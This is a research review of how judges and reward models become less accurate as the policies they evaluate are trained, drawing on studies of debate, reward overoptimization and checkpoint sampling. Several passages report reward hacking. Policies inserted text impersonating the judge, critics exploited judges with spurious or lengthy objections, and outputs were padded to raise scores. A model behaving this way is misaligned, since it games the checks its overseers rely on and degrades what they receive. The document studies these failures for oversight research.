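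In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama-3-8B models to debate the harder QuALITY questions, with a version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They first fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts about earlier debates and consultancies, then kept it fixed while the debaters trained. The judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher with the fully trained debaters than with the initial ones, and averaged 77% across checkpoints. With a single adviser instead of debaters, it averaged 68% and showed no clear trend.

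The reported p-value for the four-point gain is below one in a million, which is surprising for a test on 433 questions. Comparing two checkpoints with one verdict per question would give a standard error of up to about three points. The analysis presumably pooled many transcripts, and if it treated repeated verdicts on the same question as independent, the p-value is too low. The gain also comes from a single training run.

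The judge's accuracy with single advisers stayed flat during training, but the kind of mistake it made changed. The share of advisers it believed rose from 36% to about 50%. Since advisers are right half the time, the earlier formulas for approval and error rate imply that, if accuracy stayed at 68%, the false positive rate (the share of wrong advisers believed) rose from about 18% to 32%, while the false negative rate (the share of right advisers disbelieved) fell from 46% to 32%.

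Judge accuracy fell in Khan and colleagues' study but stayed flat in Arnesen and colleagues', perhaps because the judges differed. Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest advisers more than 90% of the time, whereas Arnesen and colleagues had trained theirs to expect an adviser to be wrong half the time. A judge's starting bias can therefore affect whether its accuracy rises or falls.

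The trained debaters used 96% more quoted words than the initial ones, while the trained advisers used 70% fewer and repeated themselves. Debaters' win rates with the original judge and with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98. For advisers the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

Rebuttals contributed little. The judge was right 75% of the time when it read arguments from two advisers who hadn't seen each other's. Most of debate's advantage over a single adviser seems to come from reading both sides. This could be different for questions that the judge can't settle with a quotation.

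### Results since 2024

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a judge during training. The researchers trained a policy similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In one setup, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the policy also played a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

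Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the judge's verdicts and actual correctness. With $c$ the share of outputs that are correct, $a$ the share approved and $J$ Youden's statistic,

$$\text{MCC} = J\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{a(1-a)}}.$$

This means MCC can change as the policy improves, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. For a judge with a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10%, MCC falls from 0.61 to 0.49 as the share of correct outputs rises from 50% to 90%. Between 65% and 75% correct, near the range where this policy started and peaked, MCC drops by about 0.02.

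Without a critic, MCC fell steadily. The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy first improved and then declined. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the policy held its peak accuracy.

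| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues pooled several runs and estimated a 99.87% probability that the critic setup had the higher peak. The comparison over time is less certain because the critic setup used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. The judge could therefore seem to stay accurate for longer partly because the policy was changing more slowly. But slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

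In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge but let the policy answer the critic. The weaker judge's MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate as that of the standard judge with a critic, and the policy reached nearly the same accuracy. How quickly a judge deteriorates may matter more than its initial accuracy.

A critic can also mislead the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to at most 150 words. They describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the policy became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

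Newer studies with human judges have not tracked their accuracy as a model is trained. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and 507 human participants across five experiments. In the main comparison, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), while a single adviser did not improve accuracy. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a confidence interval of about ten points either side of 57.6%. Participants may therefore not have done better after the debate than the 50% expected from guessing.

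Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the second change was not statistically significant. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) reports higher judge accuracy with debate than with consultancy on questions involving images. Kenton and colleagues summarise *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate without training helps only when the critic can classify answers better than the judge. No published study appears to measure human accuracy at successive checkpoints of debate training.

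### Choosing and spacing checkpoints

The studies measured progress in different ways, so their curves are not directly comparable.

| Study | Judge | Points measured | Progress measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues, correctness reward | People | 3 | Training step |
| Kirchner and colleagues, helpful role | People | 1 per round | Round |
| Khan and colleagues | Model | 20 debaters, no training | Tournament rating |
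| Arnesen and colleagues | Model | Several, number not stated in the text | Win rate |
| Kenton and colleagues | Model | Throughout training | Training step |

The choice can change the apparent shape of a decline. In this hypothetical run, the judge loses two points of accuracy every thousand steps:

| Step | Reward | KL divergence | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 10 | 78% |
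| 2,000 | 0.80 | 14 | 76% |
| 4,000 | 0.85 | 20 | 72% |
| 8,000 | 0.87 | 28 | 64% |

Accuracy falls in a straight line when plotted against training steps. Against KL divergence, it falls faster as training goes on, from 0.2 points per unit at first to one point per unit at the end. Against reward, it looks almost stable and then drops sharply, because half of the decline happens over the last 0.02 of reward. Someone who saw only the reward plot might conclude that the judge had suddenly failed.

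Training steps are a convenient measure of progress within one run, but they are misleading for comparing runs with different learning rates or batch sizes, as in the critic experiment. KL divergence makes runs from the same starting policy easier to compare, but it also counts harmless changes of style, and it tends to be larger for longer outputs when summed over the whole text.

Comparing judge accuracy with reward shows how much accuracy developers lose for each gain in approval. This requires the same judge throughout, so Kirchner et al.'s rewards from different rounds can't be compared. Reward also doesn't show whether a debater has improved when it plays against a copy of itself, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. therefore rated debaters by their results against other versions.

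A sensible approach is to save checkpoints often and run a cheap model judge on all of them, then pick a few for people to assess. Spacing these evenly by KL divergence usually puts more of them early in training, when the policy changes fastest. They should include the starting policy, the final one and any the developers might release. If training runs in rounds, some should come from the middle of a round. Kirchner and colleagues found that the helpful role's task accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, so accuracy is low at a round's last checkpoint.

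Spreading the same total number of verdicts over more checkpoints makes each estimate less precise. Suppose researchers collect 2,000 verdicts and accuracy is around 80%. With 1,000 verdicts at each end of training, the estimated change has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Fitting a straight line to five evenly spaced checkpoints with 400 verdicts each raises the standard error to 2.5 points. Five checkpoints are usually worth the lost precision, because two can't reveal a dip and recovery or a late collapse. Researchers should choose the checkpoints before seeing the verdicts, since picking the most striking one afterwards exaggerates the change.

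Comparisons between training methods need checkpoints with similar task performance. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped training the correctness-only policy earlier, when it was less accurate but its solutions were easier to follow. The fair test of checkability training is whether people judge the resulting model's solutions more accurately than those of a correctness-only checkpoint that solves the same share of problems.

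## Reward models scored on outputs from successive policies

A reward model scores every output that the policy writes during training, so its scores at each checkpoint are already available. If developers keep the reward model frozen, any change in its measured accuracy must come from the outputs or the labels. Measuring that accuracy requires finding out which outputs are really better, which takes more work than collecting scores. Much of the published evidence therefore consists of average scores, which are only loosely related to accuracy.

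### Drawing new pairs at each checkpoint

To measure a reward model's accuracy at a checkpoint, developers draw two outputs for each held-out question, using the same sampling settings as in training. A labeller who can't see the reward model's scores picks the better output. Developers then compare the reward model's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on held-out pairs from the starting policy. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% with an 80% chance requires about 1,370 pairs per checkpoint.

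The same people should label old and new pairs in one shuffled batch, because the original labels may have come from different people following different instructions. A second person should label some pairs from every checkpoint to measure how often people agree. Suppose each label matches the majority view with probability $q$, independently of other labels. Two labellers then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. If agreement falls from 77% on the starting policy's pairs to 67% on current ones, $q$ has fallen from 87% to 79%. The measured accuracy of a reward model that always matches the majority would fall by the same eight points.

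Developers need to test a reward model on pairs of outputs from the same checkpoint and on pairs from different checkpoints. The first test measures how well it ranks what the policy writes now, and the second measures whether it is correct when it scores later outputs above earlier ones. Suppose every output at a late checkpoint opens with a paragraph of padding, which makes it worse but adds three points to its score. Both outputs in a pair from that checkpoint get the extra points, so accuracy can stay at 75%. If a late output is paired with one from the starting policy, only the late one gets them, and the reward model will usually score the worse output higher.

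### Human preference as optimization increases

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, made both comparisons in an early application of RLHF to language models. They collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models and policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" reports a test of how far policies could be optimized against an early version of its reward model. The test used a range of policies trained with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those by the posts' own writers. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labellers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference. Each policy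 came from a separate run, so the results describe the effect of increasing optimization, not changes across the checkpoints of one run.

When both summaries came from policies trained with human feedback, the reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time. That is above chance, but how good it is depends on how often labellers agree with each other. On summaries of news articles, for example, the larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

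ROUGE, a simpler measure that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary, also lost accuracy. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised starting models and about 50% of pairs from the trained policies. Nobody had trained those policies to score well on ROUGE, so an evaluator can become less accurate on a new policy's outputs even if it was not used to train that policy.

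Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward model for particular weaknesses. They asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited version. The larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate among a separate group of people. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it 62.6% of the time and people 76.4%. A policy could therefore gain reward by writing more, and the trained policies did write longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered people's preference for the policies' summaries over the reference summaries by about five percentage points. Developers can repeat this test on outputs from each checkpoint, and it needs far less labelling than a general measure of accuracy because the better version is known in advance.

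### Two reward models from one dataset

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) looked for overoptimization without collecting new labels. They split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the outputs with both. The two average scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were less prone to this divergence than smaller ones.

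The second reward model can help detect only errors that the two models don't share. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers comparing the same kinds of replies, so both models would learn any bias those workers had, and their scores would rise together. A widening gap between the scores is good evidence of overoptimization, but scores that agree may both be wrong. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may fail in the same way. They limited replies in this experiment to 32 tokens, which left the policy little room to exploit a preference for length.

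In a more direct check, crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policy from different points in training. Reward scores predict how often people will prefer one snapshot to another. The policies improved during training, but by much less than their scores predicted.

Part of this discrepancy arose because the reward model and the crowdworkers judged different text. During training, the reward model scored single replies to conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the two snapshots they were comparing. When Bai and colleagues ran the reward model on those conversations, its predictions came significantly closer to the crowdworkers' choices. Any comparison of a reward model with people should use exactly the text that the people judged, so that a difference in prompts isn't mistaken for an error in the reward model.

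The crowdworkers who supplied the human labels agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time and often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. The experiments measure how well a reward model predicts the crowdworkers' preferences, not how well it judges whether a reply is correct.

### Accuracy on pairs from better policies

Bai and colleagues also report something close to an accuracy series for a single reward model. They tested their final one on held-out pairs from three stages of data collection:

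| Source of the replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial assistant, before RLHF | 74% |
| Best of several replies (usually 16), chosen by an earlier reward model | 70% |
| RLHF policies, updated about once a week | 67% |

This reward model had trained on data from all three stages, so the decline can't be due to its having seen no examples from the later policies. It did see fewer of them, 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from the RLHF policies compared with 44,000 and 52,000 from the earlier stages. If Bai and colleagues held out 5% of each set, as they did in their standard split of the earlier data, the seven-point fall is about four standard errors, too large to be sampling noise.

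They attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good replies apart, which seems plausible. As outputs become more alike, accuracy falls even for a reward model with exactly the right scores. If the typical score gap shrank from 1.05 to 0.71, that alone would lower accuracy from 74% to 67%. The table therefore can't show whether the reward model became less precise. Splitting the pairs by how strongly people preferred one reply would help settle this, since a less precise reward model would do worse even on pairs with a clear winner.

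Bai and colleagues found a related effect within a single set of pairs. They kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and the reward model's accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest that good replies are harder to rank, that the training data contain few of them, and that two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. Another problem is that filtering by the reward model's own score favours replies that the model scores too highly.

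### Average scores against a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model of the kind described earlier. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured the gold score of its outputs during optimization.

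They optimized in two ways. Reinforcement learning changed the policy itself, without a KL penalty in most runs. Best-of-$n$ sampling left the policy alone, drew $n$ outputs for each question and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The outputs it keeps have a different distribution from the policy's, with a KL divergence of

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

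Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and $R(d)$ the average gold score minus that of the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly overoptimization removes it. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$.

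Setting the derivative to zero gives the turning point. For best-of-$n$, the derivative is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gold score peaks at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta$, so the peak is at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*.$$

With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for reinforcement learning, $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, which is a KL divergence of about 20.

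| KL divergence | $d$ | Average gold score, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

At a KL divergence of 148, the gain from training has fallen back to zero. For best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain peaks at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples per question. It would fall to zero at $d = 5$, but that takes about 200 billion samples per question, so best-of-$n$ would never reach that point in practice.

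The peak for reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the coefficients. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106. Developers who estimate $\beta$ from early checkpoints could therefore badly misjudge when to stop training. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold near that point.

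Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure, that curve had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

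The effect of the amount of preference data is less clear. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More data helped after that, but the coefficients did not follow a simple pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes this gap and develops a theory that treats the amount of data and the distance the policy moves as separate limits.

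Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score, so equal KL divergences don't mean equal amounts of optimization across the two methods. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence.

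### What a falling average implies about accuracy

The gold curves show the average quality of the policy's outputs. They do not show how often the proxy ranks two outputs correctly, although the two are connected. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward $r$:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\lambda$ measures how far training has gone. This is the exact solution when developers maximize reward minus a KL penalty of weight $1/\lambda$, and real training only approximates it. If $g$ is the gold score, differentiating its average gives

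$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[g] = \text{Cov}_\lambda(g, r).$$

The average gold score rises while the current policy's higher-reward outputs tend to be better, peaks when reward and quality are uncorrelated among those outputs, and falls when the correlation is negative. The slope of the curve therefore depends on how the reward model scores current outputs, while its height reflects all the changes since training began. In the padding example, quality falls while padding spreads. Once every output contains the same padding, optimizing the reward can improve the outputs again, even though they are still worse than they once were.

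Pairwise accuracy can be well above chance while the covariance between reward and quality is negative. Suppose 5% of outputs exploit the reward model and the rest are ordinary. The reward model ranks 75% of ordinary pairs correctly but always scores an exploit above an ordinary output. Its accuracy over all pairs is still about 68%. If exploits average 5 standard deviations higher in reward and 10 lower in quality than ordinary outputs, using the standard deviations among ordinary outputs as units, the covariance is about −1.7, so further training makes the policy worse.

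This happens because accuracy counts a serious ranking error and a trivial one equally. Labellers should therefore record how much better the preferred output is. Developers can then estimate the covariance between reward and quality from the same pairs they use for accuracy. For random pairs of answers to the same question, the covariance is half the average product of the reward gap and the quality gap.

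Random error in the reward model can't by itself make quality fall. Suppose the model's score equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Outputs that score two points above average are then, on average, one point better than average. Gao and colleagues show that more optimization would still improve quality in this case, but by less than the score rises. They think the decline comes mainly from outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores no longer track quality.

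### Why more of the original data may not help

Gao and colleagues give the example that a reward model may learn that longer answers are always better if they are better throughout its training data. Suppose true quality is $4\ell - \ell^2$, where $\ell$ is length in hundreds of words, so the ideal answer has 200 words. The reward model can learn only a score of the form $w\ell$. The starting policy writes 50 to 150 words, a range in which longer answers are always better, so the fitted $w$ is positive and the reward model ranks every pair correctly. A later policy writes 250 to 350 words, a range in which longer answers are always worse, so the same reward model ranks every pair wrongly.

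Even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers, the fitted $w$ would be positive, while the best fit for the later policy is negative. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward model unable to represent human judgment exactly has a different best fit for each policy, and this is an extreme case. A more flexible model could in principle learn the whole curve, but it would need examples of long answers.

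With $\pi_i$ for the current policy and $\pi_1$ for the starting one, their reweighting gives an old comparison of answers $a$ and $b$ the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(a)\,\pi_i(b)}{\pi_1(a)\,\pi_1(b)}.$$

With enough data, minimizing the weighted loss finds the best reward model for the current policy, but only if the data includes answers like the ones the policy now produces. In the length example, reweighting answers under 150 words can't show that quality falls after 200 words.

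Long texts also make the weights extreme. If the current policy is just 5% more likely to produce each token of two 100-token answers, the pair's weight is about 17,000, and a few such pairs could dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights heavily. In their language model experiments, they used

$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1w}\right)^{0.001}.$$

No pair can get a weight above 1.0023 under this formula. A pair that the current policy is a million times less likely to produce still gets a weight of 0.986. Even at $w = e^{-100}$ the weight is about 0.9, so the formula removes most of the correction that the theory calls for.

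### Results of the reweighting

Ackermann and colleagues report reward-model accuracy before and after reweighting only for a small artificial task, in which a policy chooses points on a plane. They define accuracy as agreement with the true reward on pairs drawn from the current policy. Accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining with full weights after 200,000 samples made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and the policy then improved further.

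For language models, they report how often a gold reward model preferred the policy's output to a reference answer:

| Model and task | Standard training | With two reweighted retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries (three runs) | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot instructions | 66.1% | 69.5% |

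The method also did better when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, with a win rate of 70.4% compared with 57.0%. The method added about 19% to the running time.

The policy improved, but this doesn't show that the reward model became more accurate on current outputs. Ackermann and colleagues also measured the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the starting one. In a test with one run per method, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came without a new reward model.

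Retraining could explain the rest even if the weights had no effect. A second reward model trained on the same data may make somewhat different mistakes, as the models trained on the two halves of Bai and colleagues' data did, and the policy has not yet learned to exploit them. Ackermann and colleagues did not test this by retraining with equal weights. They did try several stronger (less flattened) weightings, and win rates varied between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend. If the weights were responsible, stronger weighting would probably have made a more consistent difference.

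Scoring both reward models on both sets of pairs would settle the question. The figures here are hypothetical:

| Reward model | Pairs from the starting policy | Pairs from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 62% |
| Retrained, equal weights | 74% | 63% |
| Retrained, reweighted | 72% | 67% |

In this case, reweighting would account for four of the five points gained on current pairs but would lose two points on the old ones. A gold reward model makes the labelling practical because it can score any number of new pairs.

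### Reward models and rule-based checkers in reasoning tasks

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a rule-based checker that compares the final answer with a key or runs unit tests. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, notes that such checkers need problems with known answers and usually give no feedback on intermediate steps. Learned reward models can score answers to problems without a known solution and give feedback on intermediate steps, but many of them generalize poorly. According to the survey, their performance can drop when questions come from a new domain or difficulty level, or when the reasoning has a different format. This weakness is most common in models that return a score without writing a critique.

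The format of a policy's outputs often changes during training, even if the questions stay the same. For example, the policy that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correctness began to solve each problem several ways in one solution. A test set of solutions from the starting policy would not show how well a reward model scores such text. Liu and colleagues report that reward models that score each step can lead to severe reward hacking in reinforcement learning, possibly because they are trained on too few step-level labels. The same models are often the better choice for selecting among finished solutions, so good results at selection don't show that a reward model is safe to train against.

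Rule-based checkers can lose accuracy too. Suppose a checker accepts decimals such as "0.5" but rejects fractions such as "1/2". If 10% of the policy's correct answers are fractions at first and 40% are later, the false negative rate rises from 10% to 40% even though the rule hasn't changed. Developers can find these errors by rechecking a sample of each checkpoint's rejected answers with software that recognises equivalent expressions.

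### Collecting new comparisons

Unlike reweighting, new human labels can supply judgments of outputs that the starting policy never wrote. About once a week for five weeks, Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its replies, added these comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model from scratch. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs more alike, so they deployed several snapshots at once to keep the data varied.

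To test whether the source of the data mattered, they trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One learned only from comparisons of the initial assistant's replies. The other's data was divided equally among the three stages of data collection, so two thirds of it was newer. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. Because the experiment compared the policies, it would take a direct test of the two reward models on pairs of replies from the current policy to show whether better accuracy was the reason.

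Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate how much repeated labelling could help. Suppose developers divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model before each. If every round follows the same curve and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k).$$

With the earlier values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a single round to $d = 8$ gains 1.35. Four rounds of $d = 2$ gain 1.45 each, or 5.8 in total, because each round stops before its reward model starts to fail.

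This estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes that a new reward model is as useful in the fourth round as in the first, but Bai and colleagues' final reward model was less accurate on pairs from the later policies, even after training on some of them. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula and expect it to fail when the rounds are very short.

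## Separating harder problems from errors that are harder to see

An evaluator may approve a larger share of a policy's wrong outputs late in training for two reasons. The wrong outputs may now come from harder problems, on which the evaluator was always less reliable. Or the errors may have become harder to see on equally hard problems. Developers can tell these apart by grouping the wrong outputs by problem difficulty and comparing checkpoints within each group.

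### Splitting the rise into two parts

Suppose the evaluator approves 20% of wrong outputs on easy problems and 50% on hard ones. At the first checkpoint, 30% of the wrong outputs are on hard problems, so the false positive rate is $(0.7 \times 20\%) + (0.3 \times 50\%) = 29\%$. Training then fixes most of the mistakes on easy problems, so that 80% of the remaining wrong outputs are on hard ones. The false positive rate rises to 44%, although the evaluator's rate on each kind of problem hasn't changed. If the evaluator then approves 30% of wrong outputs on easy problems and 60% on hard ones, the overall rate reaches 54%.

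| | Hard share of wrong outputs | Approved, easy | Approved, hard | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 30% | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| More hard problems | 80% | 20% | 50% | 44% |
| Errors also harder to see | 80% | 30% | 60% | 54% |

In general, let $w_g$ be the share of wrong outputs that fall in difficulty group $g$, and $f_g$ the false positive rate in that group. With 0 for the earlier checkpoint and 1 for the later one,

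$$\text{FPR}_1 - \text{FPR}_0 = \underbrace{\sum_g (w_{g,1} - w_{g,0})\,f_{g,0}}_{\text{mix part}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_{g,1}\,(f_{g,1} - f_{g,0})}_{\text{within-group part}}.$$

In the example, the mix part is 15 points and the within-group part is 10. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa introduced this kind of split in 1955 to compare rates between two populations.

The split can depend on which checkpoint's shares and rates are used as weights. Suppose the easy rate had stayed at 20% and the hard rate had risen to 62.5%. The overall rate would still be 54%, and the formula would still attribute 15 points to mix and 10 to within-group changes. Weighting the within-group changes by the old shares and the mix changes by the new rates would instead give 21 and 4 points. The two versions differ in where they count the combined effect of hard problems becoming both more common and harder to judge.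 Researchers should choose a version in advance or report both.

If the questions have stayed the same, the number of wrong outputs gives a quick check on whether losing errors on easy problems could explain a rise in the false positive rate. When training removes some errors and leaves the others alone, the number of wrong outputs that the evaluator approves cannot grow. Removing a share $r$ of the errors can therefore raise the false positive rate from $F$ to at most $F/(1-r)$. To raise the share of errors on hard problems from 30% to 80% by removing errors alone, training must remove 62.5 of every 100 errors, all on easy problems. If the policy still makes nearly as many errors as before, the loss of easy ones can't explain a large rise, unless the policy has also begun to fail on hard problems that it used to solve.

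### Choosing the groups

Difficulty should be a property of the problem, fixed before the policy answers. If developers group problems by how often the current policy solves them, problems change groups as the policy learns. Grouping by a feature of the output, such as length, is worse because the policy might learn to hide mistakes in long answers. If long answers are classed as "hard", the formula will include the effect of this concealment in the mix part.

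In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-using agents, the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37% on runs longer than 16 steps, because the last five screenshots were not enough to confirm that the agent had completed a long task. Developers could safely group such tasks by the number of steps in a reference solution, but not by the number the agent took, since an agent can learn to take more steps.

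Zhou and colleagues define a problem's difficulty as the average success rate of their 15 models, with 64 attempts each. That requires an answer key, so they also tried an estimate without one. They drew eight answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and measured how much the answers disagreed. If a share $p_j$ of the $K$ answers are the $j$-th distinct answer, the estimate is

$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{-\sum_j p_j \log p_j}{\log K}.$$

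Eight identical answers score 0 and eight different ones score 1. If four answers agree, two others agree with each other, and the last two are each unique, the score is 0.58. The main trends with difficulty were the same under this estimate. Its weakness is that a problem looks easy if the small model makes the same mistake on it every time.

A success rate estimated from a few attempts is noisy. If a model solves a problem half the time, it has a 36% chance of getting three or fewer correct answers in eight attempts, so a cutoff at three would often class the problem as hard. Broad difficulty groups cause a related error, because the "hard" problems that the later checkpoint gets wrong may be harder than those the earlier one gets wrong. Some of the effect of the change in problem mix is then counted as a change within groups.

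Finer groups reduce this problem, but eventually some groups contain wrong outputs from only one checkpoint. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, address the same problem for ordinary prediction models. One of their models predicts employment from census data with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. They compare error between the two states only for the kinds of people found in both. This splits the drop in accuracy into three terms instead of two: the effect of moving from West Virginia's mix of people to the shared mix, the change in error within the shared mix, and the effect of moving from the shared mix to Maryland's.

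Suppose developers drop the easy problems and add very hard ones. Of the later checkpoint's wrong outputs, 40% are on hard problems and 60% are on very hard problems. The evaluator now approves 60% of the wrong outputs on hard problems and 75% of those on very hard problems. Its overall approval rate for wrong outputs is 69%, up from 29%. Only the hard group appears at both checkpoints.

| Step | False positive rate | Change |
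|---|---|---|
| Old mix to hard problems only, old rates | 29% to 50% | 21 points |
| Hard problems, old rate to new rate | 50% to 60% | 10 points |
| Hard problems only to new mix, new rates | 60% to 69% | 9 points |

The last 9 points are ambiguous because nobody knows whether the evaluator would have missed as many of the starting policy's errors on very hard problems. Developers can find out by running the starting checkpoint on the new problems.

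The finest grouping puts each question in its own group, which leaves only the questions that both checkpoints get wrong. Wen and colleagues compared checkpoints this way, so a shift towards harder questions can't explain the rises they measured.

Splitting the rise also takes more data than detecting it. Suppose each checkpoint in the first example supplies 200 wrong outputs. The total rise of 25 points has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is clearly real. The within-group part of 10 points has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be zero. Most of that uncertainty comes from the starting policy having only 60 wrong outputs on hard problems. Collecting 240 such outputs instead would reduce the standard error to about 4 points.

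### What makes errors hard for a model judge to detect

The example assumes that the evaluator misses more errors on hard problems. This is often untrue of model judges, which showed no such trend in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The mix part would then be close to zero, and a shift towards harder problems would explain little of any rise in the false positive rate.

This result is more surprising because each judge marked answers from all 15 models together. Weak models make a disproportionate share of the mistakes on easy problems, and their mistakes are easier to catch, so that alone should have made judges look better at catching errors on easy problems.

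Two judges did show the assumed pattern. When set to reason at length before giving a verdict, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B caught a larger share of the errors on easier problems than on harder ones in all three subject areas. Developers need to measure the group rates for their own judge before attributing anything to difficulty.

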